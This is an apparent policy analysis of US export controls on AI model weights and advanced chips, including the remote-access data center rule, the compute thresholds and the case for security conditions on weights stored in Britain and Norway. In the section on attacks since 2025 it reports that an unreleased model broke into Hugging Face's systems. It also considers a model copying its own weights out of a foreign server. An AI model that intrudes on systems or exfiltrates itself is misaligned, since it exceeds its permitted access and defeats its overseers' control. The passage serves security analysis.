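Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, no entry on the Commerce Control List names model weights. A closed general-purpose model trained in the United States is therefore ordinarily EAR99 again, so sending it to Britain or Norway does not in itself require a licence.

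The company still has to check whether another entry covers its model, which is more likely if the model is specialized. ECCN 4D004, for example, covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defenses to take data or change how it runs. A general model that is good at hacking probably falls outside this entry, because its developer did not design it for that purpose. A model trained only to write such programs might fall within it, and would then need a licence or an exception even for Norway.

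A model built specially for a weapon may instead come under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers. These generally require a licence even for exports to allied countries. Since 2024 an exemption has covered many transfers to approved users in Britain, but Norway has no equivalent.

BIS said it dropped the control on weights because licence requirements based on destination and use would handle transfers more effectively, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026). However, destination controls on EAR99 weights are very limited, covering heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea but not China. Under the EAR, an American developer could apparently send closed weights to an ordinary private company in Shanghai without a licence, provided it did not know of a prohibited use or user. The developer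 would need a licence to send the same company the advanced chips to run those weights.

The headquarters test for weights no longer applies either. The London subsidiary of an Indian company could not have received a copy under License Exception AIA, but it can now receive one without a licence. A Chinese-owned company in Oslo can too, unless one of the rules below applies to it.

### Uses and recipients that still require a licence

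Parts 744 and 746 of the EAR apply to EAR99 items as well as listed ones. For model weights, the most relevant rules are these:

- **Weapons.** The company needs a licence if it knows that a recipient anywhere will use the model to develop chemical or biological weapons. Similar rules cover nuclear and missile work, with some exceptions for allied countries.
- **Military intelligence.** Section 744.22 restricts all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items, if they are for military intelligence organizations of China, Russia and certain other countries. The recipient may be located elsewhere.
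- **Listed organizations.** Most entries on the Entity List require a licence for every item subject to the EAR. A British address makes no difference.
- **Embargoes.** A copy stored lawfully in London would generally need a licence to go on to Cuba, Iran or North Korea.

The rule on listed organizations may soon cover more companies. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to companies that listed organizations own by 50% or more, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. If it ends then, a Norwegian data center company half-owned by a listed Chinese group would face the same restrictions as its owner. The US lab would have to check the host's shareholders before giving it a copy of the weights.

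BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular export needs a licence because of the risk of a prohibited use. It used this power in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China. Such a letter could cover weights without a change to the control list, but BIS would have to connect the export to one of the uses or users in part 744.

### The policy statement of May 2025

When Commerce announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued a policy statement, dated 13 May 2025, on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that some work involving models trained for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country might need a licence under the existing rules in part 744.

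One example was an exporter that sends advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will train such a model on them. Another was a provider that already has the chips and uses them for such training. US persons could also need a licence to support the training, so an American engineer working at a Norwegian site might need one even if the site's owner had no connection with the United States.

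In each case BIS was concerned with people who know that the model will serve a weapons program or a military intelligence user. The statement does not set a minimum amount of computing power, so a Norwegian provider could need a licence to train a small model on fifty chips if it knew that a Chinese military intelligence agency would use it.

The statement explains existing law and created no new requirement. It did not depend on the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal of that rule left the underlying requirements in place. The statement dealt with chips and services used in training, but part 744 also applies directly to finished weights.

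### Why advanced chips need no licence for either country

The November 2026 rule ended the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and returned to a list of destinations, which does not include Britain or Norway. Morrison Foerster describes this as restoring the earlier requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considered their risk of diversion higher than normal.

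An exporter can therefore send Nvidia's most advanced chips to a Norwegian company in Norway without a licence or an exception, as long as it knows of no prohibited use or user. The older restriction on buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country still applies.

This leaves Britain and Norway without the special status they had in the trusted tier. A British cloud company, for example, needs a licence to move chips from London to Singapore. An American competitor does not, because BIS exempted companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter reports the transaction. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes these reports as monthly. They list all the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and the chips' TPP, among other details. Under the Diffusion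 Rule, companies from anywhere in the trusted tier could apply for the same universal status to build in Singapore.

The commerce secretary could also add either country to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and BIS mentioned import restrictions and a lower export control status as possible consequences. There is no sign that BIS has Britain or Norway in mind.

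### The new control on data centers

Section 744.24 restricts chips according to who will use them from a distance. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), to stop companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by renting chips in third countries. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.)

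A licence is necessary when three things are true:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips, servers containing them, or related software and technology.
2. They know that a data center will use the items to supply computing power to or for a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.
3. The computing power is more than 12 million TPP in aggregate.

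The data center can be anywhere, including Britain and Norway. BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial.

The new section covers renting out chips, which BIS's advisory opinions had treated as outside the EAR. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the rule narrows that position. BIS still does not treat the rental as an export, but it controls the chips and requires a licence when they are used for certain customers. An American company that buys chips in the US and runs them in Virginia seems to fall outside the section, because those chips never go abroad.

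**Linked data centers.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between buildings. BIS adds sites together and counts them as a single system when they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data, even if their only connection is digital. A site in Norway and another in Britain could therefore count as one.

**Later changes of use.** The control also applies to chips lawfully exported for another purpose, whether or not they move. If a data center later starts supplying more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

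US export controls still cover a US chip after a European manufacturer has built it into a server. The usual allowance for foreign products with little controlled US content does not apply to these servers.

**Recommender systems.** BIS exempted commercial systems that only rank, filter or recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. The exemption has a reporting condition. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify, even if they also make recommendations. 日本時事新聞 notes that adding a generative model to a shopping service could therefore take it outside the exemption. The distinction could matter in Norway, where TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is based in Beijing, stores European users' data at a site in Hamar. TikTok's recommendation system would qualify more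 easily than its tools for generating video.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Chips support several number formats, and the highest result counts. The calculation excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

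Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The GPU in its newer GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers:

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

GB300: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP

The thresholds are then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H200s exceed it

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200, so 201 GB300 GPUs exceed it

Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so three full racks are enough, which is very few for a large AI data center. A customer with only 200 of these GPUs would also struggle to train a frontier model. If each GPU sustained 2 × 10^15 operations per second, about 40% of its maximum 8-bit speed, all 200 would perform 4 × 10^17 per second. They would take 250 million seconds, or almost eight years, to reach the old 4E091 threshold of 10^26 operations.

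The threshold makes more sense for other kinds of work. A few hundred GPUs can fine-tune a large open model or run one for many users, and BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them. A low threshold also makes it harder, though not impossible, for a customer to assemble a large cluster from small contracts with unrelated providers. However, it brings ordinary commercial customers under the rule. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as important subjects for public comments.

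### A Norwegian site with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose a Norwegian company runs a data center with 1,000 GB300 GPUs (60 million TPP), which it bought without needing a licence. In January 2027 the Oslo subsidiary of a Chinese software company asks to rent some of them. Neither the subsidiary nor its parent is on a US restricted list, and the operator knows of no military use.

| Arrangement | Computing power | Licence under section 744.24? |
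|---|---|---|
| The subsidiary rents 150 GPUs | 9 million TPP | No |
| It rents 300 GPUs | 18 million TPP | Yes |
| It rents 150 GPUs in Norway and 150 at a linked site in Britain | 18 million TPP | Yes |
| A Swedish company rents 300 GPUs to train a model for the Chinese parent | 18 million TPP | Yes, if the operator knows |
| The subsidiary rents 300 GPUs only to rank products in an online shop | 18 million TPP | No, subject to reporting |

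The Norwegian operator would need a licence before starting the service under the 300-GPU contract. Its supplier would not have broken section 744.24 if it shipped the chips without knowing of such plans. If the operator had told the supplier about them before shipment, the supplier would have needed a licence for the original export.

The operator has to investigate who owns its customers, directly and indirectly. The subsidiary's Norwegian registration is irrelevant because the test applies to the ultimate parent. The operator also could not safely ignore signs that the Swedish company was working for someone else.

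The count is harder if the subsidiary can draw on any of the 1,000 GPUs but normally uses 100, because the operator has to decide whether to count 100 or all 1,000. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. A fixed allocation of 150 GPUs would be much easier to defend than access to a shared pool.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". Two unrelated groups that each rent 7 million TPP are below the threshold separately but above it together. A cautious operator would add them up, at least until BIS clarifies the rule.

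The control could also affect a US lab that hosts its model at the site. A customer from outside D:5 can count as working "for" a Chinese company if it trains a model for that company, helps with the training or provides the company with a model. A lab that ran a dedicated copy of its model on 300 GPUs for a Chinese-owned bank might therefore create a licence requirement, even though the bank never received the weights. With an ordinary API, Chinese-owned customers might use only a small share of the chips, and it would be hard to tell how much computing power the lab was supplying to each.

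Because BIS removed the foreign direct product rule for weights, the Chinese-owned subsidiary could train its own model on 150 GPUs and send the file to its parent, unless the model contains other material subject to the EAR or falls under another restriction. The current rules limit how much computing power the subsidiary can rent but place few restrictions on what it produces with that power.

### Services that began before the rule

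Data centers that were already supplying more than 12 million TPP to such companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The penalty is vague, but the most obvious risk for a Norwegian operator is that it could no longer buy American chips, which may worry it more than a fine.

BIS also said that its earlier rules already covered a data center if its main remote user had its headquarters in a D:5 country and used more than 50% of the computing power. On this view, a small site can need a licence without reaching the new threshold. For example, a Norwegian data center with 150 GB300 GPUs has only 9 million TPP, but a Chinese company that rented 100 of them would use two thirds of the site's computing power.

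BIS argues that the old rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from training models in data centers abroad. A customer that takes most of a data center's capacity benefits from the chips much as their owner does, so it is reasonable to ask whether that customer is the real end user.

However, BIS's advisory opinions on renting out computing power contained no 50% limit. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable" and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns. An operator that relied on the opinions would have a respectable defense for its past conduct, but would take a larger risk by signing a new contract of this kind now.

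### The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

Model weights also appear in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips going to China and Macau that have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 TPP, qualifies on computing power, but the GB300 does not.

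The exporter must keep total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to no more than 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and production for China must not take foundry capacity away from American customers. The buyer must also screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The remote access requirements include a condition on passing weights to undisclosed users.

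This rule is legally binding, but it applies only to applicants who want to send chips to China or Macau under the new review policy. It does not create a general licence requirement for weights. A US lab that copies a model to Norway has no such chip licence, so it has no reason to comply with the licence's conditions.

US export rules could affect a host in an allied country indirectly. A Norwegian company that rented H200s from a buyer in China might have to identify itself and accept limits on what it did with the weights it trained. It would face none of these conditions if it rented H200s in Norway.

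### What replaced the country tiers

The United States has not adopted another worldwide system of country tiers. It has instead promoted exports, made agreements with individual governments and considered new restrictions:

| Measure | Type | Effect on a model hosted in Britain or Norway |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Program | Voluntary support for exporters; no exemption from the EAR |
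| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal | Non-binding agreement | Cooperation with Britain; no export authorization |
| Tiered chip licensing, reported in March 2026 | Withdrawn draft | None |
| Chip Security Act, GAIN AI Act and Remote Access Security Act | Bills | None unless enacted |

The American AI Exports Program comes from an executive order of 23 July 2025. Under it, companies form consortia to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. In March 2026 the International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, announced that it would accept proposals for 90 days from 1 April. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium. One always offers a full package, while the other forms for a particular deal and supplies only the parts that deal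 needs.

A British or Norwegian data center could host an American model through such a package. Taking part is voluntary, and under the order, consortia are expected to comply with export controls. Unlike License Exception AIA, the program does not authorize exports.

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding, in September 2025. It covers cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, but is not legally binding and grants no licences. US officials paused work on it that December during a wider trade dispute. Norway appears to have no comparable AI agreement with the United States, but this does not affect whether an export there needs a licence.

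The draft that became public in March 2026 would have mattered much more. Fudan University describes a worldwide system based on the size of each purchase:

- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have faced relatively light requirements.
- Larger projects would have needed US approval before the exporter could apply for a licence.
- Projects above 200,000 GB300s would have required security assurances from the host government and investment in the American AI industry.

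The draft would not have exempted any country for being a US ally. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Its sites across Europe could have come under close US supervision. The draft might have been stricter for such a company than the Diffusion Rule, which let trusted-tier companies buy chips for trusted countries without a cap.

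Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, accepted that the draft could help prevent diversion but thought its worldwide scope was too broad. He worried that the government would use licences as leverage over allies. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect President Trump's position. The government had withdrawn the draft from interagency review by 13 March, so its thresholds have no legal force.

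Several bills would go further than the current rules. The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to include location verification, which could affect servers in Britain and Norway as well as in riskier places. The GAIN AI Act, as Fudan University describes it, would block exports of chips above 4,800 TPP until American demand had been met. Its supporters tried to include it in the annual defense bill for 2026, but Congress left it out.

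The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is closer to the subject of section 744.24. It would let BIS regulate remote access directly, without having to find an export or transfer of the chips. This could remove the legal difference between a data center in Virginia and one in Norway. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

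None of these measures sets general conditions for storing closed weights abroad. The short-lived June order to Anthropic, the US government's most direct action on frontier models in 2026, covered only two named models.

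## Whether storage by allies should carry US security conditions

A US developer can now keep its most capable closed model in an ordinary London data center without meeting any BIS security standard. The argument for bringing the storage conditions back rests on four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights.
2. Each foreign site gives thieves another way to reach a copy.
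3. Developers and hosts, left to themselves, will spend too little on security.
4. US export law can set a minimum standard that hosts in allied countries will accept.

The argument for security conditions needs all four of its premises. BIS explicitly argued for two of them, that stolen weights spread and that storage abroad adds risk. The best support for the premise about spending comes from the policies of a developer, Anthropic. If developers would protect their weights well anyway, for example, the conditions would add paperwork but little security.

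### What supporters and critics asked for

In the preamble to the Diffusion Rule, BIS defended a worldwide licence requirement partly on the grounds that it could then attach conditions even to low-risk exports. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries outside China, and thought the danger of this kind of diversion was greater with weights.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, strongly supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the Trump administration to keep the rule in force while revising it, and to place "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". The company argued that models were approaching expert knowledge in some areas of biology and that the United States had to keep such technology out of the wrong hands. The rest of its proposals were about chips,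 and it did not mention the storage conditions, so its support for controlling weights was clearer than its support for requiring specific physical security measures in Norway. An older statement, Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights*, recommends regulation that encourages strong cybersecurity at AI developers, wherever they are.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, was interested in export controls for a different reason. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) connects them with a possible coordinated pause in dangerous AI development, which would be hard to maintain if unknown groups held copies of the most capable models.

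Nvidia, the most dismissive of the critics, said in January 2025 that the rules "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and complained that they covered technology already found in gaming PCs. This was an objection to controls on hardware. Nvidia did not discuss the weights of closed frontier models, which consumers cannot buy.

Oracle rents out data centers around the world, and one of its executives criticized the draft rule in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025). He objected to the requirement that validated end users meet FedRAMP High, writing that thousands of commercial data centers outside the United States did not meet it and had "no reason" to. But he accepted that the government must control the development of frontier models abroad if they could lead to artificial general intelligence.

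Microsoft wanted to remove the chip caps and keep the security requirements. Its *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* praises provisions that would place AI components in "certified, secure, and trusted datacenters", though it does not mention weights.

The Trump administration objected mainly to the burden. Commerce said in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). By November 2026 BIS had a more specific reason for dropping the control on weights, which was that controls based on destination and use would work better. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 nevertheless told agencies to help developers defend their technology against hackers and insiders. The administration thus accepted that developers needed protection,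 but it preferred helping them to imposing rules.

### How long a stolen copy matters

Two leaks of less capable models support the premise that theft is irreversible. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model the company had supplied, and Mistral could not recover the leaked weights either.

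However, a model loses value with age. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that gap persists, a thief gains a few months' lead over anyone who waits for an open model.

This weakens the premise more for commercial theft than for dangerous uses. A few months may be enough for a major cyberattack, particularly if defenders have not yet used the same model to find and fix their weaknesses. An average gap across many benchmarks is also weak evidence of the gap in one dangerous skill, where a closed model may be much further ahead. The developer of an open model may also have trained it to refuse some requests or left hazardous material out of its training data, although users can often undo such safeguards.

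Restrictions on chips would not do much to limit the damage after a theft. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, and one of Nvidia's H200 chips has 141 gigabytes of memory:

2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2, so 15 H200s can hold the weights

Running the model well would take more chips, since they also need memory for users' text. But a few dozen H200s would be plenty to serve a small group, and the January 2026 rule allows Chinese companies to apply for far larger numbers. Chip controls are better at limiting how many people the thief can serve than at stopping the thief from running the model.

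### How much risk a foreign site adds

Every site has its own technicians, locks and network equipment, and a thief needs only one of them to fail.

The size of this effect depends on how many sites a developer uses. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from the developer's US systems and a 1% chance at each foreign site, and that storage conditions would halve the foreign figure. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the sites as independent:

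| Foreign sites | Yearly risk without conditions | Yearly risk with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 9.6% |

A lab with a single Norwegian site faces most of its risk at home, where the BIS conditions did not apply. Those conditions would have given more protection to a lab with copies in ten countries. But a developer usually runs the same software at every site, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to reach every copy, however well the Norwegian site is guarded.

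Public evidence on attacks since 2025 does not point to foreign data centers as the weak spot. It covers several kinds of incident that are easy to confuse:

- **Business data.** In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, and taken the names and email addresses of some of its customers. OpenAI's own systems, including those that hold its models, were not part of the breach.
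- **Trade secrets.** In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data center software. He had copied them in 2022 and 2023 while working for Google in California. The files were valuable, but they were not model weights.
- **Copying through queries.** Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. This transfers some of a model's abilities without anyone touching the weights.
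- **Attacks by models.** An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also determined that another upcoming system, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity.

No leading US developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that their security works, because a foreign intelligence service would try to avoid detection, and a developer that discovered a theft might have no legal duty to announce it.

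The Hugging Face breach gives reason to expect the risk to grow, because a capable model lets a small group attempt attacks that would otherwise take many skilled people. The model itself could also be the intruder, a possibility BIS largely overlooked in its conditions, since the staff checks in paragraph 18 apply to people. A model running in Norway already has its own weights in the server's memory. The limits on outgoing data in paragraph 15 might have slowed an attempt to copy them, though BIS wrote those limits to stop human thieves.

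### What developers promise without a rule

Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, which are expensive to train and which a rival could use to compete with them. But if a terrorist group used a stolen model to make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who had no dealings with the developer. A company that weighs the price of better security against only its own expected losses will therefore tend to buy less security than the public would want.

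Anthropic's policies illustrate the problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company has safety and security measures that keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy specified the protections required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause.

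Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", enough to resist routine operations by leading state hackers. For its own such models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a less demanding standard it already uses, to more of the likely routes to such weapons. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

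Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused to improve their security while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The company says this situation has not yet arisen. Its policy is therefore good evidence that it wants all developers to have stronger security than it will promise alone, but not that its actual security is poor.

In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop. People who work for a host in Norway might count as insiders if they have access to systems that handle the weights. The BIS conditions at least required background checks for them.

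OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, gives more detail on technical protections. It lists encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a requirement that more than one person approve access. These measures overlap with much of what BIS wanted from a foreign facility. The description does not commit OpenAI to a particular RAND security level. OpenAI sets out its own approach to severe risks in a separate Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026.

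A developer can make its standards legally binding on a host by putting them in a contract. The lab in London could require the Norwegian host to provide guards, staff checks, a yearly audit and immediate notice of a break-in, much as it would have done to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. If the host broke these terms, the lab could sue or move its servers. But damages would not bring the weights back, and the lab decides what to require and whether to enforce it, so the contract holds the host only to the level of caution the lab chooses.

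### Laws that already require security

Several laws now partly regulate the security of model weights. The most direct is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in ECCN 4E091, but its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights. The duty does not depend on where the servers are, so it appears to cover a copy in Norway.

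California does not prescribe a level of security, however. A developer could publish a fairly modest plan, comply with it and later replace it with a weaker one, provided it published the change and its reasons. The reporting duty is also narrow, since a developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore never have to report a quiet theft by a foreign intelligence service. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, contains similar duties.

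The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. A US developer that offers its model to customers in Sweden or Poland must comply even if it runs the model in Norway or Britain. The meaning of "adequate" is open to argument, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to show compliance. OpenAI uses its own framework to summarize publicly how it follows the code.

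British and Norwegian laws set more general security duties for services and sites, with no special standard for a building that holds a frontier model. Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require many cloud providers to take appropriate security measures, and a bill that the government introduced in November 2025 was designed to extend such duties to large data centers. Britain also has a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. Norway's new Electronic Communications Act has required data center operators to register and maintain adequate security since January 2025.

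| Safeguard | Binding? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No | Mainly Anthropic |
| Contract with the host | Yes, on the parties | The developer |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, on large developers | California's attorney general |
| EU AI Act, article 55 | Yes, for models on the EU market | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but helps show compliance | European Commission, through the Act |
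| British cloud security rules | Yes, on covered providers | Information Commissioner |
| Norwegian data center rules | Yes, on operators | Norwegian Communications Authority |

Together these protect fairly well against ordinary criminals and careless operators. None clearly requires a US developer to defend a copy in Norway against a leading state, although the BIS conditions would probably not have required that either.

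### Whether allied hosts would accept American terms

A Norwegian data center company that wants an American lab's business has good reason to accept security clauses. It would probably have disliked some details of the BIS conditions more than the idea of having security conditions at all.

Oracle's complaint about FedRAMP High is relevant because paragraph 14 applied the same controls to buildings with weights. Glueck warned that meeting the standard involves annual outside audits and would change the economics of building data centers. He also noted that FedRAMP requires government data to stay in the United States, which would make no sense for a site in Norway. However, his estimate of thousands of affected data centers included many that would never hold a controlled model. The expense would be easier to justify for the few that did, and BIS could have reduced it by accepting European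 certifications with similar controls.

A more serious difficulty is that allies may not trust the US government to use export law predictably. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, and Just Security called its breadth unprecedented. The order probably relied on the Commerce Department's power to require a licence by letter.

*Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British lawmaker complained of hospitals and researchers losing crucial technology overnight. A French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Smith, Microsoft's president, thought foreigners had misread an attempt to take the model off the market everywhere. But he accepted that customers would not buy American services without confidence in "continuity of supply".

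Fortune (2026) reported that foreign users regained access after about two weeks. In the letter lifting the restrictions, Commerce wrote that the models no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This wording suggests that the order could have affected copies on foreign servers as well as queries over the internet.

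These politicians were angry about losing access, which does not show that Britain would reject rules on encryption or guards. Commerce also acted when it was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, so hosts face the risk of a sudden order even without the storage conditions. But the episode makes it harder to present export law as a neutral security standard. A Norwegian host might reasonably ask for assurance of supply before rebuilding its server halls to meet American requirements.

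Strict terms could also lead customers to choose other models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the control on closed weights encouraged middle-group countries to turn to open models, including Chinese ones. The Cato Institute told BIS that American success depends on models spreading worldwide, because developers learn from how people use them. These objections are weaker against storage conditions in Britain and Norway, because customers could still have queried American models over the internet, which would have kept supplying usage data. Customers would instead have been hurt by slower or more expensive service if developers had opened fewer foreign sites.

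### Other ways to require the same protection

Governments could put security requirements in their own contracts. Cloud companies already accept FedRAMP's controls to sell to US agencies. Britain's health service could refuse to buy access to a model unless the developer protected every copy of its weights to an agreed standard. This would need no new export rule, and a British buyer could write the terms itself.

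Procurement rules reach only companies that want government business. The contract would also have to cover every copy of the model. Otherwise the developer could build one secure site for the government and serve other customers from the same weights at a cheaper, less secure site.

Under an agreement between governments, the Norwegian authorities could inspect private buildings in Norway, which BIS never found a way to do, and share the results with BIS. The United States could promise to give notice and consult before cutting off a model. In 2025 Anthropic proposed agreements of this general kind for countries at high risk of chip smuggling that wanted to host more than 50,000 American chips, but not for Britain or Norway. The existing US–UK technology deal would be a poor substitute because it is not binding. A new agreement could take years to negotiate and would still need domestic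 law or contracts to bind the companies.

The most complete alternative is a federal law that applies to the developer and every copy of the weights it controls, whether in Virginia, London or Oslo. The law could regulate the developer, as California does, while setting a specific minimum security standard and requiring outside audits and reports of any theft of weights, even if nobody has been hurt. This would close the largest gap in the BIS conditions, which do not cover copies in the United States. It would also solve part of Anthropic's collective action problem, because American competitors would have to meet the same standard.

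Anthropic thinks that outside bodies should decide whether frontier developers' safety arguments are good enough, and that countries should harmonize their standards. Smith also supports giving the government better tools. He told Nolan that the only regulatory tool officials had found for an urgent risk in June was "an export control tool". But that month's executive order set up a voluntary review before release and avoided a licensing system, so the administration seems unlikely to propose mandatory security rules soon.

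A law of this kind would fit the most common arrangement, in which a US lab runs its own model on foreign servers. If the lab gives a British company a separate copy, export conditions have an advantage because the EAR apply to that company and to anyone who later receives the weights. A duty on the developer may end when it hands over the file. For those copies, the United States would still need either an export condition or a British law that protects weights to a similar standard.
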